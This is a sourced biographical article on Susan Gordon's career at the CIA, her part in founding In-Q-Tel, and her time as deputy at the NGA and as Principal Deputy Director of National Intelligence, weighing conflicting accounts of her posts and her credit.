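# Sue Gordon's career: CIA analyst, In-Q-Tel, and Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence

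## Education and CIA career, 1976 to 2015

Susan M. (Sue) Gordon is a former American intelligence officer who spent most of her career at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which she joined as an analyst in 1980. In 1998 and 1999 she helped create In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that brings commercial technology to the agency. In January 2015 she became deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Defense Department's agency for imagery and maps. Her last government post, from August 2017 to August 2019, was Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence (PDDNI), the second-ranking position in US intelligence.

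The Intelligence Community (IC) is the group of US government agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence, mainly for the president. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Highest Levels*, a profile of Gordon as PDDNI, puts their number at 17. For decades the head of the CIA, the Director of Central Intelligence, also headed the whole community. Congress split the two jobs after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and since 2005 a separate Director of National Intelligence (DNI) has headed the community, supported by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing on the Nomination of Susan Gordon* (2017), Senator Angus King said the new office was created because of a lack of communication between the agencies. Gordon answered that as a CIA officer she had not seen the need for it at first, since the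 CIA itself was created for much the same purpose of bringing other agencies' intelligence together. She said she changed her mind because ODNI brought the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security together with the foreign intelligence agencies.

The PDDNI is the DNI's Senate-confirmed deputy. In July 2017, Gordon filed the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees*, a career and disclosure form. She wrote in it that the deputy takes over all the DNI's powers when needed, chairs a committee of the agencies' deputy heads, and runs ODNI day to day as a kind of chief operating officer.

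Before 2015, Gordon worked at the CIA, which had four directorates. The Directorate of Intelligence handled analysis. On its public web pages, the CIA (2001) said this directorate produced most of the agency's finished intelligence, meaning assessments that draw on both secret and open sources. The Directorate of Operations ran spies and covert action. The Directorate of Science and Technology built collection systems, including the U-2 spy plane and several generations of reconnaissance satellites. The support directorate handled services such as logistics, personnel, security and buildings. Officers could spend a whole career in one directorate, and Gordon's record stands out mainly because she moved between them.

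### Duke and recruitment

Gordon attended Duke University from September 1976 to May 1980 and earned a Bachelor of Science in zoology. She played on the women's basketball team and captained it three times. Neu (2015), writing for Duke's sports information office, called her the only three-time captain in the team's history. Ten years later, Duke Athletics' *Duke Women's Basketball 50th Season* called her the first. When she arrived, the team had no scholarships and sometimes lost by 50 points or more. In her senior year, it won 14 games and lost 13, beating North Carolina and Virginia.

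Within zoology she concentrated on biomechanics and functional morphology, which she called "the engineering of living systems". In ODNI's *Women's History Month Spotlight*, a 2019 interview, she said she could not choose between a doctorate in biomechanics and law school, figured she should get a job, and signed up for a CIA interview on campus in her junior year. Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director at the time, had worked with her father, a naval officer, on the Pentagon's systems analysis staff, and thought she would make a good operations officer.

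The CIA hired Gordon to analyze Soviet biological warfare, but the post no longer existed by the time she had her security clearance. She told Duke Athletics that she arrived at 21 and learned she had 30 days to find another position or lose the clearance. In Neu's account, the clearance took so long that she started on Soviet weapons systems instead. The two accounts are broadly compatible, and Gordon has repeated the story of the abolished post at least three times.

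Her accounts vary more on what she moved to. In 2019 she said it was Soviet satellite telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft radios back to its operators, but in later accounts she said it was Soviet missiles. Her first office, the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, handled both, so both versions could be right, though her job titles fit satellites better. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Susan Gordon*, a year-by-year list of her posts, places her in a current intelligence group for the first year, in a branch for antisatellite weapons from 1981, and in a branch for the technical analysis of spacecraft from 1983.

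Gordon has argued for years that zoology was good preparation for her intelligence work. In a December 2024 talk, reported in Hofrichter's *Event Recap. “Susan Gordon”*, she said that "Mechanical engineering is just applied zoology." She reasoned that zoology is an inductive science, in which the student observes a system and works back to how it functions. Intelligence analysts do the same with a foreign weapon. The argument is stronger for her own speciality than for zoology in general, because inferring from a skeleton how an animal moves is similar to inferring from telemetry what a satellite can do. It is also an argument made in hindsight, since the CIA hired her to work on biological warfare and she moved to satellites because she had a month to find another position.

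### Posts at the CIA

The dates below are the ones Gordon entered on the questionnaire, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reprinted with the hearing.

| Years | Post | Where in the CIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980–1982 | Current events analyst, Office of Scientific and Weapons Research | Intelligence |
| 1982–1985 | Satellite technical analyst, same office | Intelligence |
| 1985–1988 | Programme manager, Office of Development and Engineering | Science and Technology |
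| 1988–1995 | "Various leadership positions", Office of Scientific and Weapons Research | Intelligence |
| 1996–1998 | Director, Office of Advanced Analytic Tools | Joint office of Intelligence and Science and Technology |
| 1998–1999 | Special assistant to the Director of Central Intelligence | Director's office |
| 1999–2004 | Independent contractor | Outside the staff |
| 2005–2007 | Career break | Outside the staff |
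| 2007–2009 | Director, Office of Special Activities | Science and Technology |
| 2009–2012 | Deputy director, Information Operations Center | Operations |
| 2012–2014 | Director of Support | Support |
| 2014–2015 | Special assistant for cyber and director, Information Operations Center | Director's office |

For three of the posts, the right-hand column differs from the form. Gordon put the programme manager's job, which was in the Office of Development and Engineering, under the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research. Gordon put the Office of Special Activities under a "Directorate of Scientific and Weapons Research", a name that matches none of the four directorates. Both offices belonged to the Directorate of Science and Technology. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group that publishes declassified documents, described Development and Engineering as long the directorate's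 most important office, and found Special Activities in the same directorate on a 2011 CIA organisation chart. Gordon's official biography from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency also places Special Activities there. Gordon listed the third post, the Office of Advanced Analytic Tools, under Science and Technology alone, while the CIA described it as a joint office with the Directorate of Intelligence.

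In 1985, Gordon moved from studying other countries' spacecraft to working on American ones. She managed programmes in the data systems group of Development and Engineering, which helped to develop and operate reconnaissance satellites. Three years later she returned to analysis as a manager. The National Academy of Public Administration lists four jobs over the next seven years: chief of a space missions branch (1988–1990), deputy director of an information systems division (1990–1991), deputy director of a defensive systems division (1991–1993), and director of a division for critical defence technologies (1993–1995). According to the same list, she spent the year before 1996 as executive assistant in the office of the CIA's Executive Director, a staff job at the top of the agency and her first job outside technical work.

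The Office of Advanced Analytic Tools was the first organisation Gordon built, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited her as its architect and first director. Its job was to find, develop and test software and methods for the CIA's analysts and get them into use. In a strategic plan of August 1996, the Directorate of Intelligence admitted that most of its employees in the 1980s had seen computer knowledge as something for "experts", and it set itself the goal of becoming a leading user of technology. It ran the office jointly with the Directorate of Science and Technology to combine the analysts' knowledge of the problems with the engineers' knowledge of the tools. In a March 1997 speech published by the CIA, the head of analysis presented the office as a way for the two directorates to pool their talents while money was tight.

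Sources differ on when she left the post. Gordon gave 1998 on the Senate form, and the National Academy of Public Administration gives the same year. Jeffrey Richelson's *The Wizards of Langley*, a history of the Directorate of Science and Technology, lists her as director from 18 July 1996 to October 2000. The earlier date is much more likely, because by 1998 she was special assistant to the CIA's director, George Tenet, assigned to design In-Q-Tel, and from 1999 she was no longer on the staff. A permanent successor may have taken over in October 2000, but that is a guess.

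After leaving the CIA's staff, Gordon worked as a contractor for five years, and she stated on the form that the agency was her only client. She then took about two years off to raise her children.

She came back in 2007 as head of the Office of Special Activities, which supported operations against terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. She was also the Intelligence Community's point of contact for biological research and engineering that could help collect intelligence and run operations. This work drew on her degree, 27 years after the agency cancelled her job in biological warfare.

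Gordon became deputy head of the Information Operations Center, the CIA's centre for cyber operations and analysis, in September 2009, according to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, described the center's work as a blend of human intelligence and technology, which helps to explain why it was part of the directorate that ran spies.

From January 2012 Gordon ran the Directorate of Support, which handled worldwide security, logistics, finance, information technology and personnel for posts at home and overseas, according to a Cipher Brief column that Senator Mark Warner entered into the hearing record. She told the senators that she had changed how the directorate delivered facilities, finance and security around the world. She counted this among the smaller changes of her career and In-Q-Tel as a big one. At the 2024 talk, Hofrichter reported, she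 called the directorate post "probably the one job she really hated leaving". On the form, Gordon disclosed that the Senate committee had interviewed her for its investigation of the September 2012 attack on the US mission in Benghazi, Libya. She gave no reason for the interview, but the attack happened during her first year running the directorate, whose responsibilities included security.

This job ended in November 2013 according to the NGA's biography, or in 2014 according to the form. She then returned to the Information Operations Center as its director and also served as the CIA director's senior adviser on cyber. In these roles, she had to work cyber capabilities into everything the agency did and protect its information, operations and officers from other countries' hackers. She held both roles until she moved to the NGA on 1 January 2015.

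*Sue Gordon*, a biography from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says she rose to senior executive positions in all four directorates. Her posts from 2007 onwards directly support this for Science and Technology, Operations and Support. The claim is less clear for Analysis, where her highest job wholly inside the directorate was head of a division. It probably rests on that job or on the jointly run tools office.

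Gordon listed ten honours on the form. In 1995 she received the Arthur S. Flemming Award, which then went to ten outstanding federal employees under 40. She received CIA Director's Awards in 1996 and 1998, and the Distinguished Intelligence Medal in 1999, the year In-Q-Tel was founded. After the gap in her staff service, she received the George Tenet Award for Leadership and the Donovan Award for Excellence in Operations in 2012, a third Director's Award in 2013, and a second Distinguished Intelligence Medal in 2014. She also received two Presidential Rank Awards, a government-wide honour for senior career officials, at the Meritorious rank in 2014 and the higher Distinguished rank in 2016, after she had moved to the NGA.

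### How many years at the CIA

Most biographies say Gordon spent 27 years at the CIA. CSET uses that figure, as do Harvard's Belfer Center in *Susan M. Gordon* and USGIF, a geospatial intelligence trade foundation, in *The Honorable Susan M. Gordon*. The figure cannot be a simple count from 1980 to 2015, which would be about 35 years.

The figure works if only staff service counts. Gordon was on staff from 1980 to 1999, about 19 years, and from 2007 to the start of 2015, about 8 more. She gave years without months, so the total could be anywhere from roughly 25 to 27.5 years. The NGA's "more than 25 years" is therefore the safe wording, and 27 is reasonable but towards the top of the range.

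MITRE, the nonprofit research organisation on whose board Gordon sits, says in *Susan Gordon* that she spent 29 years at the CIA, but these dates give 27. Her contract work does not explain the difference, since adding those five years would make about 32. The error most likely comes from including her two and a half years at the NGA, from January 2015 to August 2017, which would bring the total to a little over 29. Gordon may have encouraged the confusion by calling herself "a nearly 30-year career CIA officer" on the form in 2017. In *DNI Coats Statement on the Senate Confirmation of Susan Gordon*, Dan Coats (2017), the DNI whose deputy she became, credited her with nearly three decades of intelligence experience without assigning all of it to the CIA. ExecutiveGov's 2014 description of her as a 34-year veteran counts every year since 1980, including the two in which she had no job in intelligence.

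## Her part in founding In-Q-Tel

The CIA funded its own breakthroughs in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the late 1990s private companies were spending far more than the government on information technology, and the agency had fallen behind. Government Executive's *Raising The Ante* (2002) reports that Ruth David, who came from Sandia National Laboratories in 1995 to run the Directorate of Science and Technology, had to ask for internet access at her own desk. David found that the agency relied on a handful of large contractors familiar with the CIA, and she did not think new software came from such firms.

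The small companies that did write new software mostly avoided selling to the government. Federal suppliers normally have to follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, and compliance costs money that a start-up would rather spend elsewhere. The government also usually claims rights in what it pays to develop, which puts off other investors. When David went looking for technology in California, start-ups told her that the CIA was too small a customer to bother with.

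### From concept to launch

Rick Yannuzzi, a member of the CIA's start-up team, wrote the fullest account by a participant, *In-Q-Tel*, published in the *Defense Intelligence Journal* in 2000. It is often treated as the agency's own history, though according to a note at the end, the views are Yannuzzi's alone. He traced the idea to David and her deputy, Joanne Isham, who proposed a new kind of partnership with private companies.

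Tenet, the CIA's director, adopted the idea in May 1998 in a plan called "Strategic Direction". Business Executives for National Security's *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), an outside review of In-Q-Tel for Congress, quotes the plan, under which the agency would start with information technology and create "an external nonprofit enterprise" with electronic links to leading researchers.

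That summer the agency assigned a few senior staff officers to work out what such an enterprise would be. Gordon's title for 1998 and 1999, on the form she filed with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, was "Special Assistant to DCI for Enterprise" (DCI was Tenet's title). Yannuzzi's author note shows that "Enterprise" was the CIA's name for the In-Q-Tel project.

With help from the consultants Arthur Andersen and the law firm Arnold & Porter, the team spent four months presenting the concept to venture capitalists, company executives, members of Congress and their staff, in Silicon Valley and elsewhere. Many of them criticised parts of the plan. The team interviewed more than 100 people in all. It also compared how government and industry already paid for research, including through federally funded research centres, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), industry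 consortia and large corporations' venture funds. It rejected the government models, mainly because they were too slow for commercial software, and proposed a hybrid.

By the end of 1998 the team was ready to hand the project over to someone from business. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, agreed to start the company. A.B. Krongard, a former investment banker who was advising Tenet, and Jeffrey Smith of Arnold & Porter, once the CIA's general counsel, worked on recruiting the board. The certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware under the name Peleus, is dated 16 February 1999. The company got its first CIA contract in March and signed a longer charter agreement with the agency in July.

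In September the board hired Gilman Louie, a computer-game designer and Hasbro executive, as chief executive. Louie and Tenet launched the company publicly on 29 September under its second name, In-Q-It. The press release listed four areas of work: use of the internet, information security, "knowledge generation" and distributed computer systems (In-Q-It, 1999). The company was renamed In-Q-Tel in January 2000. The Q refers to the gadget-maker in the James Bond films.

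### How the design worked

In-Q-Tel was an independent nonprofit corporation whose chief executive answered to its own trustees. Its first-year budget of about $28 million came entirely from the CIA. A five-year charter agreement set the general terms, and a separate funding contract came up for renewal each year. The CIA modelled the charter on DARPA's "other transactions", a type of research agreement that Congress had allowed the Defense Department to make outside the acquisition rules. In-Q-Tel could therefore offer start-ups contracts without most of the government's usual conditions. It did not need the CIA's approval for a deal, but its own board had to approve any investment above $250,000.

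All of In-Q-Tel's work was unclassified, but the CIA's needs were often secret. To deal with this, about a dozen CIA employees worked in an office inside the agency called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center. They asked the agency's 80 or so offices what they needed from information technology and received about 500 suggestions. They then removed what was classified, merged what overlapped, and gave In-Q-Tel a general list called the Problem Set. The outside reviewers believed that the CIA had never before drawn up an agency-wide list of its information technology needs.

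Companies kept title to their inventions and could negotiate freely over the income. The government received a permanent, paid-up licence to use each invention for its own purposes, but not to sell it. Some companies thought even this licence gave the government too much. In-Q-Tel and the CIA later added a narrower licence, limited to the CIA, for software that the company had partly funded. By mid-2001, the agency had waived its patent rights nine times.

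Gordon explained the reasoning behind In-Q-Tel in 2019 on *Policy on Purpose*, a podcast from the LBJ School of Public Affairs. She said Silicon Valley companies did not want to give up their intellectual property, so they would keep it, and government money would support ideas that the market alone might have dropped. The intellectual property terms match the charter, but her description of the funding fits only some of the deals. In-Q-Tel looked for products with commercial prospects and was more likely to invest where venture capitalists already had. Zaplet, one of its early partners, had just raised $90 million and was not looking for money; companies like it wanted a way into the government market.

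### Who deserves the credit

In her 2019 interview with ODNI, Gordon said she was asked in the summer of 1998 to figure out how the CIA could tap Silicon Valley's innovation, and "came up with the idea that is today, In-Q-Tel". She said it took seven months from tasking to incorporation. That fits Yannuzzi's account that the team started work in mid-July 1998, seven months before In-Q-Tel was incorporated on 16 February 1999.

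The claim about the idea is harder to accept as it stands. Tenet's plan called for an outside nonprofit in May, before Gordon's assignment began, and David's proposal came earlier still. But the plan gave few details of how the nonprofit would operate. Yannuzzi wrote that by the end of 1998 the concept "had changed considerably" from David's original, while keeping its core principles. Gordon's claim is compatible with the older sources if she meant the working design rather than the basic idea of an outside company.

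Yannuzzi's article does not mention Gordon. This is weak evidence against her having had a role, because the article credits only senior officials and the company's leaders and names no one on the staff team. Yannuzzi's own membership of that team appears only in the author note. The article calls Augustine the founder, which is correct in the legal sense, but it also says he took over a concept that the CIA team had spent months developing.

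Government Executive did not mention Gordon either. Its account relied on David, Krongard, Smith and Louie, and gave the trustees much of the credit for turning David's vision into a model. Smith was there, so he is a good witness to the board's work. Louie said the CIA "didn't quite know what it wanted" when it went to Augustine, but he joined seven months after incorporation and must have heard about that stage from others.

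Other attributions are weaker evidence. Cliffipedia's *In-Q-Tel*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, calls the company Tenet's "brainchild", which is fair only in that Tenet adopted the proposal and gave it the agency's backing. Stanford's *How The CIA Began Investing In Silicon Valley* bills Louie as the founder. The biography of Gordon in Business Executives for National Security's *Building the Base Episode 11* says she "designed and drove the formation of In-Q-Tel", but people usually supply such biographies themselves, so it adds little to her own statements.

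Two documents are more useful. On the Senate form in 2017, Gordon wrote that she was responsible for standing up In-Q-Tel "as part of the CIA leadership team". That claim is more modest than the one in the interview two years later, and the committee could check it. The 2001 review lists her among its interviewees as "Sue Gordon, Former Director, In-Q-Tel Interface Center", a post she left off the Senate form. She most likely held it for a few months in 1999, before leaving the staff, and may have been the first director, since by mid-2001 the centre had another former director and a current one. The entry puts her in charge of the CIA's side of the partnership, and it dates from long before she had a public reputation to protect.

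The evidence best fits an account in which David supplied the concept, Tenet made it policy, and Gordon led the staff work that turned it into a design, then ran the office that connected the company to the agency. Augustine and the trustees founded the corporation, and Louie built the business. It is unclear how far Gordon was in charge of the team. The 2001 review described a group of senior officials that included the head of Science and Technology, who outranked her, and no source from the time names the group's leader.

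Gordon also said in 2019 that In-Q-Tel was "almost as we imagined". Business Executives for National Security described a much more difficult start. The company began as a systems integrator, combining products already on the market for the CIA, with disappointing results. It then invited bids on specific requirements, and two of the projects went to SAIC, the kind of large traditional contractor it was supposed to avoid. It turned to start-ups after newspapers described it as the CIA's venture capital firm at its September launch and more than 250 small companies sent in ideas. Even so, of the $62.7 million it had received by the end of March 2001, it had spent only $2.6 million on shares. The team probably contributed more in 1998 by creating a charter loose enough to let the company change course twice in its first year than by anticipating today's investment fund.

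### Review, criticism and later standing

In-Q-Tel at first attracted too much interest for its small staff. About three months after the launch, Jackson's *CIA start-up will tough it out in commercial world* reported that the staff of 12 had received more than 400 inquiries. An official from the Interface Center admitted that commercial customers might fear hidden CIA trap doors in products the agency had helped pay for. The chairman of the board hoped to make the company self-funding within four years.

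Congress ordered an independent assessment of In-Q-Tel, and the CIA chose Business Executives for National Security, a nonprofit group of business leaders, to conduct it. Its panel of 30 executives worked from January to June 2001. By then In-Q-Tel had received about $81 million from the agency, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). Several panel members were initially sceptical about whether the government should compete with venture capitalists.

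They concluded that the model made sense and that progress was impressive for a two-year-old venture. Out of more than 750 proposals, In-Q-Tel had signed contracts with 23 companies, some of which would not otherwise have considered government work. Five technologies were ready for use or demonstration, and three pilots were running. One product was an electronic briefing system that the CIA had used to brief the president-elect.

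The panel mainly criticized the CIA. A new product had to pass up to six review boards before it could be added to the agency's systems, and analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from the agency. The Interface Center, which Gordon had once run, spent more effort on overseeing the company than on introducing it to people who might use its products. In-Q-Tel, the CIA and Congress had not agreed on how to measure success. The panel advised against taking on customers beyond the CIA until In-Q-Tel had proved itself there.

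These findings deserve a fair amount of weight, since the panel interviewed widely and some of its members worked for possible competitors. The panel was not completely independent of In-Q-Tel, though. One member, the venture capitalist Howard Cox, was on In-Q-Tel's board by June 2002.

*The CIA's In-Q-Tel Model* (Molzahn, 2003) reports that the CIA responded by having the Interface Center involve users earlier and by paying for pilots from a separate fund, so that an office could try a product without using its own budget. This dealt with one of the main complaints inside the agency, where programme heads had resented losing $28 million to a group of outsiders. Seven pilots were under way and three more were coming.

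In 2001, the Army Science Board objected to the model itself, saying that federal agencies should avoid owning minority stakes in private companies because seeking financial returns would distract them from choosing the best technology. Louie said that In-Q-Tel bought shares to get access to products and had to reinvest any profits. Congress still told the Army to set aside $25 million for its own fund, and by 2004 the Navy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense also had venture initiatives, according to *Assessing National Security Venture Capitalist Initiatives* (2004).

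The attacks of 11 September 2001 greatly improved In-Q-Tel's standing. By mid-2002 it had received nearly 2,000 proposals, more than 60 percent of them after the attacks. It had also delivered 19 technologies to the CIA, up from the handful the panel had counted a year earlier.

New America's *How the CIA Got into the Venture Capital Game* (January 2025) put In-Q-Tel's assets at about $1 billion and called Gordon "one of its founders". Private investors now treat In-Q-Tel's technical vetting as a recommendation. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture firm General Catalyst had co-invested in several of In-Q-Tel's early picks. It also reported In-Q-Tel's claim that commercial investors usually put in around $40 for every dollar In-Q-Tel invests. The 2001 panel had calculated $2.15, but it may have used a different measure. The $40 figure shows that In-Q-Tel invests in companies that others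 want to fund, but it doesn't show how many of those companies would have raised the money without In-Q-Tel.

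## Deputy director of NGA and second-in-command of US intelligence, 2015 to 2019

Gordon became the sixth deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) in January 2015. According to the agency, the deputy helps the director lead the NGA and manage the wider group of organisations that produce geospatial intelligence. Robert Cardillo was director for her whole time there. The two often made the same arguments in public, so it is hard to tell which of them started a particular policy.

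Part of Gordon's job was ordinary management. In her 2017 written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Ms. Susan Gordon*, she said she was the main senior contact for the agency's independent auditors. She reported steady progress towards a clean audit, which the agency had not yet achieved.

She was also the agency's advocate for industry. In an interview two months after she arrived (*NGA's New Firebrand Deputy*, Galvin 2015), she said the NGA should state its needs more clearly, make it easier for new companies to get in, and decide faster. She put most of the responsibility on the government but wanted companies to speak up when they saw the agency about to make a mistake.

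### Commercial imagery, openness and speed

Intelligence analysts were used to images that the government had collected for them based on priorities they already knew. In The Cipher Brief's *Speed, Transparency and the Future of the NGA*, a 2016 interview, Gordon said commercial satellites could cover more of the earth and help analysts answer questions they had not planned for. But there was too much data for people to sort by hand.

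The NGA issued a commercial imagery strategy in October 2015. Congress's intelligence committees praised the strategy and a project to make the most of unclassified and commercial sources in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Consolidated Appropriation Act of 2017* (2017). In September 2016 the agency gave Planet, a small-satellite company, a $20 million contract for images of nearly the whole globe every 15 days, according to Trajectory Magazine's *USGIF Hosts Second Small Satellite Workshop at NGA* (2016). Cardillo said in June 2017 that the NGA had committed another $40 million that fiscal year through CIBORG, a program that let agencies buy commercial imagery and analysis directly from approved vendors.

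Gordon called the second policy "succeeding in the open", which meant working wherever the data, technology and people were, even outside classified systems. In Nextgov's *Spy Mapping Agency Isn't Going Dark Anytime Soon* (2016), she contrasted the NGA with the FBI, which was then in court with Apple over a locked iPhone and complained that encryption was cutting off its access to information. She called the NGA's experience "materially different", because commercial imagery was showing everyone more of the world.

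The policy was not hers alone, and its best-known example began before she arrived. During the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the NGA put maps and imagery on a public website. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Growing Data Collection Inspires Openness at NGA*, Cardillo said that 99 percent of the Ebola data was unclassified but that agreements with commercial suppliers restricted most of it. He almost certainly also wrote a later column, The Cipher Brief's *A Better Picture of Global Threat Intelligence*, which acknowledges that the agency posted only about a quarter of what it could have. The rest carried official markings that barred free release. The agency did better after the Nepal earthquake of April 2015, when its site was up within hours. It also published the first detailed public elevation models of Alaska and later of the whole Arctic, a project the White House had requested.

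Gordon made her most specific promises about the third policy, faster buying. In *Deputy Director* (2016), she told users of Esri's mapping software that the government normally took years to request, build and roll out a new computer system. She said the NGA would instead have developers release software in small, frequent updates and get new tools to users in weeks, days or even hours. Within two years, it would also leave its own computer infrastructure and move to a cloud shared by the intelligence agencies. The cloud was part of the Intelligence Community Information Technology Enterprise (IC ITE), a programme to replace the agencies' separate systems with common ones.

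Some of this was already working by February 2016, when a shared mapping portal had more than 19,000 users, over twice as many as four months earlier. But Gordon was still unhappy with the pace towards the end of her time at the agency. She told a conference that "a good idea today is a bad idea tomorrow" and that the agency needed two weeks to decide whether to act on one, according to The Cipher Brief's *NGA Deputy Director Data Is the New Black*.

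### The proposal to trade data for algorithms

The NGA had decades of images in which analysts had labelled the objects, and computer vision software learns to recognise an aircraft or a ship from such labelled examples. Technology companies had the engineers to build that software but lacked the images. The agency's idea was to "invest" its data in companies and receive algorithms, trained models or improved data in return, instead of money.

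In November 2016, Gordon and Cardillo met Anthony Vinci, the founder of a company that crowdsourced data, in New York to discuss using NGA data as a currency, according to Trajectory Magazine's *NGA Offers Data for Partnerships* (2017). Vinci then joined the agency to set up the partnerships. Cardillo announced the plan on 5 June 2017. He wanted a separate non-profit company, run by someone from outside the agency, according to Breaking Defense's *Cardillo* (2017). Before he could do much, he needed money and legal authority from the House and Senate intelligence and armed services committees.

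At Gordon's confirmation hearing six weeks later, Senator Richard Burr, the committee's chairman, called the proposal "fascinating". He described it as giving data to people who needed it, with "maybe a trade-off of them sharing their algorithms with NGA". Gordon described it as the latest in a series of partnerships. The government had brought scientists into special research centres in the Second World War, and had created In-Q-Tel in the 1990s because it could no longer expect to own the innovation itself. She agreed with Burr that agencies should pursue new arrangements in an organised way.

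By September 2017 the plan faced practical objections. Taxpayers had already paid for the data, and a few chosen firms might gain an advantage over their competitors. Cardillo called the plan "purely notional" in Federal News Network's *NGA wants to swap years of government data for industry know-how*, and the agency was still discussing with Congress how to run such a trade fairly.

In April 2018 the NGA launched something more modest, a website called GEOWorks. *GEOINT 2018 Symposium* (Cardillo, 2018) presented it as the follow-up to the previous year's promise. The site offered about two dozen NGA data sets, software for working with them, and competitions. Two months later, *GEOWorks Overview to the NGAC* (Spage, 2018) described it as a test version open only to US persons. According to SpaceNews (2018), the agency kept its real problems secret by giving contestants similar ones, and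 contestants who solved them well could go on to win contracts.

GEOWorks therefore dropped the trade and gave users the same unclassified data whether or not they gave anything back. This avoided the question of favouritism, but the most valuable part of the archive was not released. The later Cipher Brief column expressed regret that the partnership had not made more progress, and Congress does not appear to have authorised the separate company. A newer cloud platform, which the agency calls its Unclassified Data Lake, is closer to the original idea. Outsiders with written agreements have been able to use it since 2024, according to NGA (2024). They can run their own algorithms on more than a million images, and NGA's *NUDL one pager* also advertises an exchange for data and models. But the platform uses the latest 12 months of commercial imagery, whereas the 2017 plan depended on decades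 of labelled images.

### Nomination and hearing

President Trump announced Gordon's nomination as PDDNI on 28 June 2017. Michael Hayden, the first PDDNI, said in FCW's *Trump taps Gordon to be principal deputy in ODNI* that the whole intelligence community "quietly exhaled" at the news. It was relieved because of rumours, reported in The Cipher Brief's *The Great Expectations for Susan M. Gordon*, that Trump and his son-in-law Jared Kushner had their eye on ODNI, amid claims that it was bloated. Stephen Feinberg, a private equity executive, had spent months interviewing intelligence officials, hoping to lead an outside review. Dan Coats, the DNI, insisted that any review should be internal.

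The hearing took place on 19 July. Gordon's part lasted 36 minutes, and only three senators questioned her. Mark Warner, the vice chairman, described one of the questions as "the ultimate lay-up". Her testimony records her plans well, but the senators didn't test them very hard.

Senator Angus King asked whether the country needed ODNI at all. Besides her point about bringing the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to the table, Gordon said the CIA could not do the job itself because different types of intelligence should not be "subordinate to any one opinion of what the right thing is". A coordinator with no collectors of its own has less stake in how much weight each type gets than an agency that collects its own intelligence.

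She described the deputy's job as being an assistant coach to Coats, with three priorities. Integration meant getting the agencies' work to decision-makers as a whole and on time. Innovation meant improving faster and faster, because everyone now had the technology that had once given the United States an advantage, and the country had to use it more cleverly than others did. The third, and her favourite, was people, which meant giving officers the tools and support they needed and making the workforce more diverse.

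Burr asked where she saw the most room to innovate. Gordon answered that artificial intelligence, automation and "augmentation", meaning software that helps analysts do their work, were both the greatest opportunity and the greatest need. Cardillo had said a month earlier that examining by hand all the commercial satellite imagery expected over the next 20 years would take eight million analysts. Gordon also named the government's own business processes, which she thought were outdated.

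Some of her commitments were much firmer than others. Burr charged her personally with getting IC ITE implemented and telling the committee about any obstacles, and she replied, "I so commit." She promised Warner she would keep pushing for commercial satellites, but noted that speed had to be weighed against the reliability of the data. She offered to be "a good partner" on leaks and mentioned cloud computing and continuous checks on employees as possible remedies. She said people were right to ask whether ODNI had grown too big or gone beyond its brief, and that Coats had suggested she lead the review.

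The Senate confirmed her on 3 August, and she took the oath on 7 August.

### The record from 2017 to 2019

Gordon most clearly carried out her commitment to review ODNI. Intelligence Community News' *DNI Coats and PDDNI Gordon announce IC transformation* reported in March 2018 that the office had developed a plan "under the leadership of PDDNI Sue Gordon". Her team asked people across the agencies what ODNI did well and badly. She and Coats then presented the findings to the staff at a town hall and began a transition of about 100 days.

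In July the office declared the work complete. It now had four directorates, each under its own deputy director, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI completes transformation effort*. The directorates were responsible for integrating intelligence, building partnerships, deciding on resources and capabilities, and fitting current work to a long-term strategy. Gordon said the goal was an ODNI "that the founders envisioned" (Government Executive, 2018). The office said it hoped for gains including a better workforce, secure data management, improved acquisition, and closer work with the private sector.

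The new structure was therefore in place, but most of the rest was still a goal. It is also doubtful that the reorganisation answered the complaint about size. HSToday quoted Coats as saying its purpose was to "streamline and focus the agency in order to reinvest in priority areas". That describes moving resources, which need not make an office smaller. The structure also did not last. By December 2020, sixteen months after Gordon left, ODNI's website listed two directorates, one for integrating intelligence and one for policy and capabilities.

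Progress on security clearances was easier to measure, but Gordon contributed less to it. In her written answers she had promised to push for consistent standards and to make it easier for cleared people to move between government and industry. In 2018 ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management began a joint overhaul of the vetting rules, called Trusted Workforce 2.0. The backlog of background investigations peaked at about 725,000 that spring and fell to about 200,000 by early 2020. ODNI helped to set the rules, but investigators at the personnel office, and later at the Defense Department, did most of the work of clearing the backlog. Within ODNI, the counterintelligence and security centre was mainly responsible for clearance reform. Gordon supported the reform as ODNI's second-in-command but did not run it.

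IC ITE was not completed, although Warner had asked for it to be. In 2018 the programme entered a second phase, and its managers replaced the goal of a single common desktop for all the agencies with that of separate systems that could work together. This change was probably sensible, and it also addressed the slow adoption that Gordon had pointed out at the hearing.

Commercial imagery continued to grow in importance, and in 2018 responsibility for buying it moved from the NGA to the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates the government's spy satellites. The policy Gordon had supported as the NGA's deputy thus continued after she moved to ODNI, where her role was to encourage the purchases that the two agencies made. Her promise about leaks was too general for anyone to say whether she kept it.

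The project closest to her own ideas was *The AIM Initiative*, ODNI's January 2019 strategy for "augmenting intelligence using machines". It called for agencies to first put their data and computing in order and adopt commercial AI tools that do a single task well. They would then invest in ways to check that algorithms are reliable and in systems that combine several kinds of data. The long-term aim was basic research into machines that could make sense of events.

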